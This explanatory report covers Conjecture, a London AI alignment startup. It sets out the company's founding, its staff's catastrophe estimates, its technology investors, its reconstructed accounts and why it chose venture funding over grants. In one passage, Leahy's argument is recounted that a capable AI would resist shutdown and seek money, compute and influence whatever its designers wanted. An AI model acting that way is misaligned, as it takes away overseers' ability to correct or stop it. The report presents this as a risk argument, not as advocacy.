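# Conjecture: how a pessimistic AI alignment company was funded by technology investors

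## What was Conjecture, and how can AI safety work be paid for?

Conjecture was a small London company that worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in 2022, and Leahy, its chief executive, announced in March 2026 that it was closing. Endole's *Conjecture Ltd*, a summary of the British company register, lists 21 employees in 2024, four fewer than the year before. The founders said publicly that AI was likely to end in catastrophe. They paid for most of their work by selling stakes in the company to technology investors, while most groups doing similar research relied on donations.

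Alignment is a problem because engineers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. They choose an objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and a training process adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it scores well. The engineers can then test the model on some inputs, but they cannot tell what it will do on the rest. A common remedy is to have people rate the model's answers and train it further towards the ones they liked. Leahy doubts that this changes the model very deeply. In 2023 he compared it to putting a smiley-face mask on the system, which stays on as long as nobody pushes too far.

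The worry grows with the system's ability. People can check a weak system's work and switch it off if they dislike the result. A superintelligence, an AI more capable than humans at nearly every task that matters, would also be better than its supervisors at checking work and at persuasion. Researchers who fear superintelligence think that one with the wrong aims could take control of the future away from people, or kill them. In *Our Story*, Conjecture explained its purpose by comparison with the Wright brothers, who learned to control a glider before they looked for a strong engine. In this comparison, language models are engines, and the glider has yet to be built.

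A catastrophe estimate, often written as p(doom), is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. There are no past cases to count, so the number is a judgement, and two people who give the same number may mean different things by it. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. Her estimate is 50% if she assumes superintelligence arrives, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% if she doesn't (leaving aside disasters from weaker AI). Her estimate also depends on the years she has in mind and what she counts as comparable to extinction.

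### From EleutherAI to a company

Leahy, a German-American born in 1995, built a partial replica of the language model GPT-2 as a student in 2019, while its developer OpenAI was still withholding the full version. In July 2020 he, Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met on a chat server and set out to make an open version of GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. They released the Pile, an 886-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, in December 2020, and their first series of models in March 2021. In June 2021 they released GPT-J, which had six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and was then the largest open model of its kind. In February 2022 they released a model more than three times that size.

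EleutherAI did all this without investors. It turned down early offers of money and used computing time from a Google research programme, and later the cloud company CoreWeave gave it access to large clusters of chips. Leahy held a day job for most of the period. Relying on volunteers and donated hardware was productive for a while, but Leahy found that an open community had trouble keeping a finding private when publication looked dangerous. Conjecture's default was instead to publish nothing until its staff had reviewed the risks.

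Black had been the technical lead on EleutherAI's plan for larger models. Alfour, who came from outside EleutherAI, had been chief executive of Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. He was the only one of the three who had run a company of any size. The three proposed to train and study their own language models without advancing the state of the art, to host independent researchers, and to sell software, though they had no particular product in mind.

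Endole records Conjecture's incorporation on 9 March 2022, and the company's own history also gives March 2022 as its start. Some writers date it to late 2021 instead, because a team of four was already at work by then. The idea was older. In *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*, which a Conjecture researcher posting as adamShimi (2022) published the day after the public launch, Leahy told readers that the company had been "in the making" for close to a year. During that time, he and his colleagues had discussed versions of it with alignment researchers and funders.

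| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | Leahy, Black and Gao start EleutherAI |
| Late 2021 | A team of four begins work on what becomes Conjecture |
| 9 March 2022 | The founders incorporate Conjecture Ltd |
| 8 April 2022 | They announce the company publicly |
| November 2022 | Research turns to Cognitive Emulation: AI systems built to reason in bounded, human-like steps that people can inspect |
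| 20 December 2023 | Black leaves the board |
| March 2026 | Leahy announces the closure |

### Who paid for AI safety in 2022

People who work on alignment full time need salaries, and experiments on large models also require a lot of computing power. One way to get both is to join a big AI developer that has a safety team. When a reader asked Leahy about this option in April 2022, he answered that the founders' research agenda was too different from those of existing groups, and that newcomers could not expect to be given a team to pursue it. The founders therefore needed their own funding.

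Most independent groups got their money from grantmakers, which take no ownership in return. Many of these funders belonged to or were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where a donation does the most good. The largest was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had funded AI safety since 2015, mainly with the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. The Long-Term Future Fund was smaller, with a handful of managers choosing its grants. In June 2022 it granted $316,000 for SERI MATS, an eight-week programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors (Bergal, 2023, *April 2023*). The Future Fund, part of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's foundation, opened in late February 2022. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million,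 of which about $20 million went to AI.

Some of that money went through regrantors, people whom a fund authorises to recommend or make grants on its behalf. The Future Fund began with 21 of them and soon had more than 100, most with budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars. They were meant to find projects that the fund's staff would never have heard of. Staff still reviewed each grant they chose, mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours.

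These sums were small by the standards of technology companies. The Future Fund's 76 AI grants and investments averaged about $260,000, which can pay a few people for a year but buys little language model training. Some were much larger, including $5 million for Ought, a group building a research assistant on top of language models.

### What a grant and a share each commit people to

A grantmaker gets the work, if it succeeds, and perhaps a report on it, while an investor gets part of the company. If she pays £1 million for new shares in a company that she and the founders value at £4 million before she invests, the company is then worth £5 million on paper and she owns a fifth of it. If somebody later buys it for £100 million, she gets £20 million, or less if the company has issued more shares in the meantime. If it fails, she loses only her £1 million. Venture capitalists, who invest in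 young companies in the hope of a large gain, can therefore tolerate many failures, because the gain from one company that grows a hundredfold covers the losses on dozens that close.

Valuing a company that has no product is guesswork, so investors often postpone it by using a convertible instrument. They pay now, and their money turns into shares later, typically when the company next sells shares at an agreed price, and often at a discount. With a 20% discount and a later price of £10 a share, £1 million converts at £8 and buys 125,000 shares instead of 100,000. Until then the money can appear in the company's accounts as a liability, so a company with plenty of cash may look insolvent. This seems to have happened at Conjecture. Endole's figures imply that it had liabilities of about £21 million and assets of about £9 million at the end of 2023, and liabilities of £376,000 a year later.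 The company cannot have repaid that much, since its cash fell by only £4.8 million over the year. A conversion into shares would explain the drop, although Endole gives no cause.

Grants and investments also come with different obligations. A grantee agrees to spend the money on the stated purpose. Founders who sell shares are much freer in how they spend it, but British company law requires directors to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole, unless its constitution gives it other purposes. Leahy reported that investors were less demanding in practice, despite this duty. He wrote in adamShimi's thread that the hurdles and strings of grants were "far greater than the laissez-faire silicon valley VC we encountered", and that some of his colleagues had not expected this. He had just raised the money and had every reason to speak well of his investors,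 but he was making a specific comparison and had dealt with both kinds of funder.

Shareholders can do more than a grantmaker to stop the work. A grantmaker can decline to renew a grant or, if it pays in instalments, hold one back, but it cannot dismiss anyone. Shareholders' votes normally choose the board, which can replace the chief executive or change what the company does. This power depends on voting control, which means holding enough votes among shareholders and on the board to decide what the company does, whatever share of it others own. For example, if founders own 40% of a company and each of their shares carries ten votes while everyone else's carries one, the founders cast 400 of every 460 votes, or 87%. Conjecture's founders said at the launch that they held a supermajority of the votes and full control of the board, and that they hoped to keep both indefinitely.

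Voting control does not, however, bring in more money. A grantee who wants a second grant has to persuade a grantmaker that the first did some good, and Coefficient Giving concedes that philanthropy has no single measure of success and poor feedback. In practice, a few people who know the field read the work and form a view. A company needs either customers or investors who expect its shares to rise in value. Leahy said in April 2022 that his investors were looking for progress more than profit at that stage, which is usual for a company a month old but cannot last forever. Founders whom nobody can outvote may still run out of money, and if they see that coming, they have a reason to please the next investor long before anyone gives them an order.

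The distinction between donors and investors was not always clear. The Future Fund made investments as well as grants, including $1 million in Manifold Markets, which runs a prediction market with play money. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was also among Conjecture's investors. Some people may buy shares because they care about the cause, so owning shares doesn't prove that someone invested for profit.

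### The question

Coefficient Giving argues that AI safety is a classic case for philanthropy. A company that makes AI more capable gets the rewards quickly and for itself, whereas the risks are uncertain and distant and fall largely on other people, so competing companies will spend too little on reducing them. Conjecture raised money from technology investors even though its founders stressed the danger and promised not to advance AI's capabilities, which should have made it hard to fund if this argument is right.

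Investors might have taken the founders' alarm as a sign that the founders understood how powerful AI would become, and been more willing to fund them because of it. They might have disliked the alarm but invested anyway, because few people could train large language models in 2021 and EleutherAI had shown that the founders could. Or they might have ignored it. If AI kills everyone, all shares become worthless, so an investor who cares only about returns gains nothing by valuing one AI company lower because its founder thinks catastrophe is likely. A grantmaker that exists to reduce the risk does have to consider how likely disaster is, because that directly affects where its money should go. Do investors reward people for stating high risk, penalize them for it, or ignore it?

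## How likely did its founders and staff think catastrophe was?

In an April 2023 survey, Conjecture's staff put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, or permanently strip it of power, at 70% or 80% depending on the question. Leahy had sounded about as pessimistic since before the company existed, but he rarely gave a number. He more often said what would happen if nobody solved alignment, or that he expected to fail. The first investors could have heard some of this before they invested, a year before the survey.

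### The staff survey

Maris Sala ran the survey, and Conjecture (2023) published the results that May as *Conjecture internal survey*. Twenty-three people from different teams answered. The company register implies about 25 employees for that year, so most of the staff probably took part.

Sala first asked for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means roughly that people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Sala then asked about the same outcome caused by AI in any way, including by people deliberately using it to do harm.

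Twenty-two people answered each question. On the first question, the median was 70% and the mean was 59%. A minority gave much lower numbers, which pulled the mean down, but nobody went below 10%. Most answers were between 60% and 80%, and a few were higher. On the second question, the median was 80% and the mean was 71%, and three people gave more than 90%. The staff therefore saw loss of control as the main danger, with misuse adding about 12 percentage points on average.

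Neither question had a time limit, which was the respondents' main complaint. Sala suspected that most had roughly this century in mind. One respondent rejected the premise altogether, and another seems to have misread the questions. Loss of control is one of the dangers that the second question covers, so nobody's second answer should be lower than their first. (The published caveat has this backwards and treats a higher second answer as the mistake.)

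Respondents also took account of whatever safety work Conjecture and others would do. Sala expected that their estimates would have been higher if they had left that work out. The 70% is therefore a forecast that assumes people like the respondents will be trying to prevent catastrophe.

Conjecture's staff had chosen to work at a company that its founders had started because they feared catastrophe. *Conjecture internal survey* also appeared on the forum LessWrong, where one commenter argued that the results would have looked much the same whether or not the danger was real, because organisations attract people who share their leader's views. The commenter added that the same numbers from Facebook's AI staff would be much stronger evidence. This is a good reason not to treat the survey as evidence about AI. It is a weaker objection to using the survey to learn what people at Conjecture believed,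 because it only explains why so many of them were pessimistic.

Social pressure is more of a problem for that purpose. The write-up does not mention anonymity, and Sala could evidently compare one person's answers to the two questions. Staff may have shifted their numbers towards what they thought their colleagues believed. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an earlier survey of people working on AI risk, raises a similar concern, because its respondents knew that the person asking put a high probability on disaster. It also suggests that estimates people give publicly under their own names tend to be lower. It is hard to say how large either effect was at Conjecture, but neither seems likely to turn a median of 10% or 20% into one of 70%.

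Sala also asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive. The 18 people who answered mostly chose 2030 or 2035. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus were predicting 2031, and Sala thought this had probably anchored the staff's answers. Everyone gave at least a one-in-four chance that AGI would arrive by 2030. They disagreed far more about how long it might take if progress were slow, and one person's range extended to 2300.

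These dates are a little later than Conjecture's rhetoric suggested. In a July 2022 interview, Leahy had described the company as the only organisation fully committed to acting as if AGI were five years away. He explained that even a 30% chance of AGI that soon would justify this, because there would be a lot to do and almost nobody was doing it. So the staff could plan for five years while thinking that seven or twelve were more likely.

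### How unusual the numbers were

Sala had based the questions on earlier public surveys, which makes the answers easier to compare with other researchers'. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some of them answered a question worded identically to Sala's first, and their median was 10%, a seventh of Conjecture's. Others answered a question about AI in general that did not mention control. Their median was 5%, which is odd because the general question covers loss of control as well as other causes. Wording alone can apparently halve or double the median, but the gap between these researchers and Conjecture is much larger than that.

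People who work on these risks for a living are more worried than AI researchers as a whole. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk, who agreed to make their answers public, gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question did not specify AI as the cause. Their median date for AGI was 2033, about when Conjecture's staff had expected it, so the two groups differed mostly in how they thought its arrival would go.

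| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture staff | April 2023 | Catastrophe because people cannot control AI, no time limit | 70% |
| Conjecture staff | April 2023 | Catastrophe from AI for any reason, no time limit | 80% |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Catastrophe because people cannot control AI, no time limit | 10% |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Catastrophe from AI for any reason, no time limit | 5% |
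| Leaders in AI safety and existential risk | February 2026 | Catastrophe before 2100, cause not specified | 25% |

The first and last rows of the table are three years apart, and AI improved greatly in between, so the table cannot show how Conjecture's staff would have compared with the summit's guests at the same time. It does suggest that Conjecture's staff were unusually pessimistic even among people who worked on AI risk for a living.

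Estimates that seem to disagree may also be compatible if they cover different periods. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10%. If the risk were exactly 10% in every decade from 2026 to 2100, the total would be 1 − 0.9^7.4, or about 54%, not counting disempowerment. A person could therefore hold both Hubinger's estimate and the 70% one without contradiction, though Hubinger did not make that extrapolation, and someone who thinks the danger will peak soon would reject it.

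### What Leahy and Alfour said

Leahy's own estimate is harder to establish. The commenter who raised the problem of selection recalled that Leahy was "at something like 90% doom", but noted that this was from memory. Leahy's own statements need some interpretation before they can be compared with the survey.

The earliest predictions were conditional. While Connor Leahy still worked for the German AI company Aleph Alpha, the hosts of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk summed up his view as that AI "will go wrong by default", meaning unless people do something to prevent it. He explained why on 16 July 2021, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 038*. He expected AGI within five to fifteen years and thought that humanity was finished if nobody had aligned it by then.

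In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*, Leahy argued that societies normally wait for a new technology to go wrong and then fix it. For example, politicians regulate faked videos once someone has faked a video of a politician. This works as long as people survive each mistake and can try again, but Leahy thought that a sufficiently powerful AI might not leave them the chance. He argued that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee will resist being switched off, because it cannot fetch coffee when it is off. A capable system will also tend to seek money, computing power and influence, whatever its designers wanted from it, because these are useful for almost any goal. Engineers already struggle to predict what a simple recommendation algorithm will do, and he saw no reason to expect them to do better with a system smarter than they are.

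Someone could accept every step of this argument about what happens if alignment fails and still think catastrophe unlikely, because she expects researchers to solve the problem in time. Rutt came close to getting a number from Leahy when he recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI for many years, considered the work worth doing even if the chance of survival was only 1%. Leahy agreed that it was worth doing but did not say the chance was that small.

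The remark closest to a numerical estimate came in the question session of April 2022, when a reader asked what would keep Conjecture loyal to humanity if it were the first to build an aligned, interpretable AGI. Leahy replied in adamShimi's thread that anyone at all being in that position would be a tremendous win: "We are talking about a top .1% scenario here!" He was ranking one very good outcome against all the others, so the remark doesn't imply a 99.9% chance of catastrophe. People survive in many of the other outcomes, such as a future with an aligned AI that nobody can interpret, or one in which nobody builds AGI for a century. He was also answering off the cuff, and 0.1% may just have meant "very rare".

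Leahy was blunter three months later, in the July 2022 interview. About his own prospects he said, "I expect to die. I expect this not to work out." He believed that researchers could solve alignment if they had a hundred years, but he mostly agreed with Yudkowsky that they would not manage it in the time available. The interview also dealt at length with an essay in which Yudkowsky, who thought that humanity would probably fail, proposed "dying with dignity", meaning that people should judge their work by how much closer it brings the world to survival, even if the world doesn't survive. Leahy liked this as a way of staying sane and thought it would keep people from desperate schemes such as blowing up a chip factory.

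He was mainly describing how he coped, but the remark was also partly a forecast. People don't usually say they expect something unless they think it more likely than not, so he presumably put the chance of failure above 50%. Unlike the argument he made to Rutt, the remark was unconditional. It is consistent with the 90% that the commenter remembered, but also with 60%.

His later statements are mostly conditional again. In June 2025, in The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), he said that humanity "just doesn't have a long future" if it shares the planet with more intelligent systems that are not aligned with it. The description of a German interview, Everlast AI's *KI-Forscher schlägt ALARM* ("AI researcher sounds the alarm", 2025), refers to a point of no return that may be only 18 months away. This gives a deadline for acting but no probability of failure.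 By 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he had become the US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that tries to prevent extinction from superintelligence. A campaigner needs listeners to believe that they can still change the outcome, so his return to conditional claims is poor evidence that he had grown more hopeful.

According to a biography on the podcast directory Ivy.fm, Alfour had long expected AI to speed up technological progress, became increasingly worried about catastrophe after trying GPT-3, and then joined EleutherAI's online community, where he met Leahy. The biography gives no probability, though his estimate may be among the 22 in the 2023 survey.

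### What investors could have known

Leahy dated the first concrete talk of a company to about September or October 2021. Nat Friedman, then the chief executive of GitHub, had offered EleutherAI his help, and asked Leahy over coffee in Germany whether he had ever thought of starting a company. Leahy travelled to San Francisco to meet Friedman, Friedman's friends and possible funders from effective altruism. By 8 April 2022, when Conjecture (2022) announced the company's launch, Friedman and six other named investors had backed it.

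The conversation with Rutt was therefore public about two months before Friedman's approach. Leahy also discussed AI risk on 3 February 2022, probably while he was still raising money, in The Gradient Podcast's *Connor Leahy on EleutherAI, Replicating GPT-2/GPT-3, AI Risk and Alignment* (2022). Anyone who looked him up before investing could have learned that he expected AGI soon and thought it would be fatal if nobody aligned it. Only later investors could have taken his more hopeless remarks into account. He made the one about the top 0.1% of scenarios the day after the announcement, and in July he said that he expected to die. The profile of him in the start-up news site Sifted, in March 2023, and the staff survey, in May, came later still.

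Investors may not have come across these public statements. One YouTube listing of the Rutt episode shows 321 views. Investors may have learned far more from Leahy in person than from any podcast, or he may have talked mostly about language models and products. The public record does not show what he told them in meetings or whether anyone asked him for a probability, and critics later alleged that he pitched the company differently to different audiences. The venture fund Plural, explaining its own investment, writes that there is "a real risk" that a machine more intelligent than people would not share their preferences. At least one investor had therefore understood the conditional argument, but Plural's explanation gives no figure for how likely the founders thought catastrophe was.

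## Who invested, how much, and on what terms?

Conjecture named seven backers when it announced itself in April 2022: Sam Bankman-Fried, Arthur Breitman, the brothers John and Patrick Collison, Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross and Andrej Karpathy. It said there were others. Ian Hogarth, a partner at the venture fund Plural, also invested but was not named. The company gave no amounts, and neither it nor the investors seem to have published any since. The company's accounts are the best evidence of the total.

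Friedman had run GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, until November 2021. Gross, an investor, had co-founded a start-up accelerator, which gives very young companies money and advice. The Collisons ran Stripe, the payments company they had founded. Breitman had co-founded Tezos, the cryptocurrency whose core software Alfour's previous firm helped develop. Karpathy had been an early researcher at OpenAI and led AI at the carmaker Tesla. Bankman-Fried ran FTX.

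All seven were individuals, and most were presumably investing their own money. This gave them more freedom than the partners of a venture fund, who have to earn a return for their own investors. An angel investor can back founders because he likes them or finds the work interesting. Friedman already knew from EleutherAI what Leahy and Black could do, and Breitman had probably seen Alfour run a team of engineers. These two could have invested for that reason, whatever they thought of the founders' warnings.

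### What the investors thought about the danger

Hogarth is the only one of the eight who seems to have explained his investment publicly. In *Why we invested in Conjecture*, he called alignment a major unsolved challenge and predicted that it would become "a key feature of advanced AI systems", because people would prefer a safer model, all else being equal. Someone who saw no risk of catastrophe could accept this argument about demand, as long as she thought customers would pay for AI that does what they want. She would also need to believe that Conjecture could sell the result before larger developers built their own, and Hogarth gave no reason to think so.

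Hogarth also wrote that solving alignment might be "a major enabler of progress across the field", which he presented as an attraction. The founders worried about the same connection. Leahy told readers of the launch announcement that a lack of alignment was arguably one of the main things limiting current models, so serious work on it would almost certainly produce ideas for making AI more capable. This was one of his reasons for keeping research private by default.

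Hogarth later became much more alarmed. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a Financial Times essay, Hogarth (2023) described a London dinner that February at which an AI researcher told him AGI was possible "from now onwards". He wrote that the concerns of several years had turned into "deep fear", and he proposed confining the most ambitious AI research to a highly secure site, perhaps under an intergovernmental body. Teaserclub's *Plural Platform*, an investment database, dates Plural's investment in Conjecture to a 2022 seed round (a young company's first substantial fundraising). The source is weak, but if the date is right, Hogarth invested when he was concerned about alignment but not yet so frightened.

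In the same essay, he said he had struggled to persuade other investors to fund alignment. He thought venture capital rewarded companies more for racing to build capable systems than for investigating how they worked. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014, so he had seen many such decisions first-hand. His criticism of the market supported his case for government intervention, but it was also an awkward admission for a venture capitalist. By his count, at least eight organisations were raising a combined $20 billion to pursue AGI in 2023, about 2,000 times the $10 million that critics believed Conjecture had raised the year before.

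Friedman's views on AI safety are less clear. In June 2023, anonymous critics of Conjecture described him as sceptical of safety concerns, citing a tweet, and as a strong advocate of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. His enthusiasm for openness suited EleutherAI better than Conjecture, which published nothing by default. However, *Consider applying to a 2-week alignment project*, a short post on LessWrong, shared a tweet in which Friedman advertised one. Perhaps he thought alignment was worth researching but found the warnings of extinction exaggerated, though two tweets are limited evidence.

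Judging by his spending, Bankman-Fried seems to have been the investor most concerned about AI safety. He funded AI work through the Future Fund, and a leaked list of his companies' investments includes almost $500 million for Anthropic, whose founders said they put safety first. Gross, the Collisons, Breitman and Karpathy do not seem to have said why they invested in Conjecture.

The critics wrote that, to their knowledge, most of the backers had little interest in alignment. One reader, who had talked to current and former staff, objected that the investors knew what the founders were trying to do and cared about it more than venture capitalists usually do. The critics replied that their own sources, some of whom had spoken to investors directly, described a pitch centred on products. Neither side named anyone, so it is hard to tell which is right. They may disagree less than they thought,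 since an investor can know that a founder fears extinction, respect him for it, and still invest because of the product plan.

### What became of Hogarth's and Bankman-Fried's stakes

In June 2023 the British government made Hogarth chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had an initial £100 million and would carry out research on AI safety. The taskforce later became the AI Safety Institute and then the AI Security Institute. The role gave him a conflict of interest, because the taskforce's work overlapped with that of companies he partly owned. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* said he had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems) or tools for making them safe.

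The UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four companies that fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Conjecture, Anthropic, the AI security company Lakera and the image-model developer Stability AI. Hogarth sold his shares in the first three at prices calculated for June 2023, when he became chair, so he could not profit from anything the taskforce did before the sale. He kept his stake in Stability AI under an arrangement that prevented him from personally gaining from it. He also sold his investment in Faculty, another AI company, which officials had considered outside the taskforce's scope.

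All of this concerned his personal holdings. He remained a partner at Plural and agreed to stay out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the taskforce's scope. The fund could therefore keep its stake in Conjecture while he was chair. He sold his own stake to take a government job, so the sale doesn't show that he had lost faith in the company.

Less is known about Bankman-Fried's stake. FTX collapsed in November 2022, seven months after Conjecture's launch, but Conjecture did not necessarily lose the money he had already paid. Administrators of a bankrupt company can try to recover money that it gave away, but if it bought shares at a fair price, they can sell the shares instead. Fortune's *FTX's venture investments in limbo with SBF in custody* (2022) described sales as more likely than attempts to take investments back. John Ray, who ran FTX in bankruptcy, called its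 $5 billion portfolio "a recovery pool for our customers", and bankers were preparing to put parts of it up for sale.

Whether any of this applied to Conjecture depends on whose money Bankman-Fried used. The launch announcement named him personally and did not mention FTX or his trading firm, Alameda Research. *Inside Alameda's European startup portfolio* (O'Brien, 2023) identified 16 European companies in a leaked list of some 500 Alameda investments, including Aligned AI, another British start-up, which received $146,000. Conjecture was not on the list. It is also missing from the leaked investments of more than $4 million worldwide.

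O'Brien warned that the list might be incomplete, and it probably was, since it left out a $3 million investment in the crypto trading platform 3Commas that appears in another database. Bankman-Fried may have invested in Conjecture personally, or Alameda may have made a small investment that the leak missed. Neither Conjecture nor the people running the bankruptcy seem to have said who ended up with the stake.

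### How much money came in

The critics estimated in June 2023 that Conjecture had raised roughly $10 million in 2022, mostly from commercial investors. They had not heard of a later round but said there might have been one. Their estimate is consistent with Leahy's comment in adamShimi's thread that the founders had wanted an investment of about eight digits to get started, which means at least $10 million. A total of $25 million also circulates, supposedly from investment databases, but no company announcement supports it.

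The accounts provide a check on both figures. Small British companies do not have to publish their income or profit, and Conjecture did not, so Endole lists only the company's assets and liabilities at the end of 2024 and how much each had changed over the year. Reversing those changes gives the amounts at the end of 2023. For example, liabilities fell by £20.76 million to £0.38 million, so they must have been £21.14 million a year earlier.

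| | End of 2023 (worked back) | End of 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | £7.66m | £2.86m | −£4.80m |
| Total assets | £8.94m | £4.34m | −£4.60m |
| Total liabilities | £21.14m | £0.38m | −£20.76m |
| Net assets | −£12.20m | £3.96m | +£16.16m |

Net assets are total assets minus liabilities. At the end of 2023, Conjecture had £8.94 million in assets and £21.14 million in liabilities, so on paper it owed £12.20 million more than it owned. A year later, it had positive net assets of £4 million.

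If convertible instruments turned into shares during 2024, as seems most likely, liabilities would have fallen and net assets risen by the same amount, without any cash changing hands. Liabilities fell by £20.76 million, but net assets rose by only £16.16 million, which suggests a loss of about £4.6 million for the year. If £0.5 million of the fall in liabilities came from paying ordinary bills, the loss was about £4.1 million. A loss of £4 million to £5 million is therefore a reasonable estimate, provided that no new investment arrived that year. The £4.6 million figure comes to about £220,000 for each of the 21 employees, which is believable for a company that rented computing power and had promised to match the pay of the largest technology firms.

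The conversion is an inference. Investors might instead have cancelled the debt, or agreed to new terms that let the company's accountants stop treating the money as debt. The filings listed by Endole are slight evidence for a conversion. In January 2024 Conjecture filed shareholder resolutions and new articles of association (a company's internal rules), as companies often do around an issue of shares. Each March it also had to confirm its details, including its share capital, to the register. It reported no changes in 2024 but some in 2025, as one would expect if it had issued shares in between.

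Some details fit less well. Endole counts only one shareholder, which is hard to reconcile with a conversion, but the count is probably out of date because three founders said they held voting shares. The government called Hogarth's stake a shareholding, which might mean that some investors had bought shares from the start, or officials may have used the word loosely.

Whichever explanation is right, Conjecture received more than $10 million in funding. At the average exchange rate for 2022 and 2023, about $1.24 to the pound, $10 million was worth £8.1 million, and Conjecture still had £7.66 million in the bank at the end of 2023. If it had received only $10 million, it would have had to run for almost two years on less than half a million pounds, with more than 20 staff for much of that time. Customers are unlikely to have covered the difference, because it had no product on sale until early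 2023. If it had spent cash at its 2024 rate, it would have used about £8.7 million by the end of 2023 and needed about £16 million, or $20 million, in total.

The £20.76 million of liabilities that disappeared from the balance sheet in 2024 is about $26 million, so the $25 million figure looks about right, though its source is unknown. The liabilities may include interest, which would mean investors paid in less than $26 million, but any shares they bought outright would add to the total. The critics may still have been right about 2022 if roughly $15 million arrived in 2023.

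Conjecture had spent most of its funding by the end of 2024. At that year's rate of spending, the remaining £2.86 million would have lasted about seven months. The company stayed open for more than a year, so it must have cut its costs, earned more from customers or raised more money. The accounts for 2025, due by September 2026, should help show which.

### Who could outvote whom

The critics understood that investors owned about a third of the company and that the founders controlled most of the votes. The investors' share implies a valuation of about $30 million if they paid $10 million for it, or about $75 million if they paid $25 million. Either valuation would be high for a company with no established product. Both figures are rough, because investors who buy at different times rarely pay the same price.

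Under British law, shareholders with more than half the votes can appoint or dismiss directors, but changing a company's articles of association takes three-quarters. If each share carried one vote, founders who owned two-thirds of Conjecture could have chosen its board on their own, but the investors could have blocked any change to its articles. To reach three-quarters on their own, the founders would have needed at least one and a half votes per share. The founders gave no percentage for the supermajority they claimed at the launch.

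The claim may have made little practical difference at the time. If most investors held convertible instruments, as the accounts suggest, they had no shareholder votes until those instruments converted. This is common when a company is very young, and early investors often have no board seat either. The founders, however, meant the arrangement to last unusually long. Leahy said that he had told investors this plainly, and that it would apply even if the company went public.

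Another reader asked whether shareholders could sue if the company acted against their financial interests. Leahy's answer dealt only with votes and what he had told investors. An investor who knew the terms before investing would struggle to complain later that the founders had kept control. But the directors still owed the company their ordinary legal duties, however many votes the founders held.

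Leahy also explained that the board had a single seat, which he held, and that if it ever grew he would have three votes and each other director would have one. He would have a majority on a board of three, but the others could tie with him on a board of four and outvote him by four to three on a board of five. Even on a small board, a majority of the shareholders could remove him as a director.

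The founders' power over the shareholders depended on their agreeing with each other. In adamShimi's thread, Leahy pledged to "remain in control of Conjecture" and direct it towards humanity's interests. A reader asked whether another founder would make the same pledge if Leahy needed their shares for a majority, and whether he could hand his control to someone else. Nobody answered in the thread. Black, who had at some point become a registered director alongside Leahy, left the board in December 2023, which made the question more practical. What happened to Black's shares is not public.

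British companies must also register anyone who holds more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or who can appoint most of the board. Endole lists only Leahy, so if the register is complete, no single investor met any of these conditions, and neither did Alfour or Black. Several investors could still own a third of the company between them without appearing on the register. The new articles of January 2024 may have changed the terms that Leahy described in 2022, but they evidently did not bring an investor onto the board, since Leahy was still the only director in January 2026, two months before he announced the closure.

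## Why did it turn to investors, and what did philanthropic funders do?

Leahy turned to investors mainly because he wanted more money than grantmakers would give a new company, and he wanted it at once. He explained this in adamShimi's thread in April 2022, after the AI safety researcher Ethan Perez asked why an alignment company needed products. Perez thought that donors close to effective altruism, such as FTX, already had plenty of money for this kind of work. He also said that products take many resources to build, and that profitable ones are especially likely to worsen race dynamics, the pressure on AI developers to move faster because their rivals do.

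Leahy replied that the founders had wanted an eight-digit sum, and that grantmakers were generally not interested in giving so much to "slightly unusual research directions and unproven teams". Investors would provide it quickly, with fewer conditions, and leave the founders in charge. A separate team could build software products, which would bring in far more money than other sources. Speed mattered because the founders expected AGI soon. If they had expected it later, and if investors had set more conditions, he wrote, "we may well have gone another route".

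Leahy wanted Conjecture to be able, within five years, to turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing a different alignment idea. He also told Perez that the plan would change if Open Philanthropy and FTX offered $200 million a year for alignment work. The Future Fund had spent about $20 million on AI in its first four months, or $60 million a year at that rate, so he was asking for more than three times as much for one company. But the remark shows that he had no objection in principle to relying on philanthropy. When another reader mentioned having $100,000 to $1 million to donate to AI safety, Leahy suggested they talk privately.

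### How well the argument held up

Leahy was right that most grantmakers could not have paid an eight-digit sum. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues wrote in their report *July 2021* that the Long-Term Future Fund had given 18 grantees $982,469 in that month's payout, an average of about $55,000 each. Bergal later reported that the fund paid out $12.16 million in the 16 months from January 2022. Conjecture's request alone would have used up most of that.

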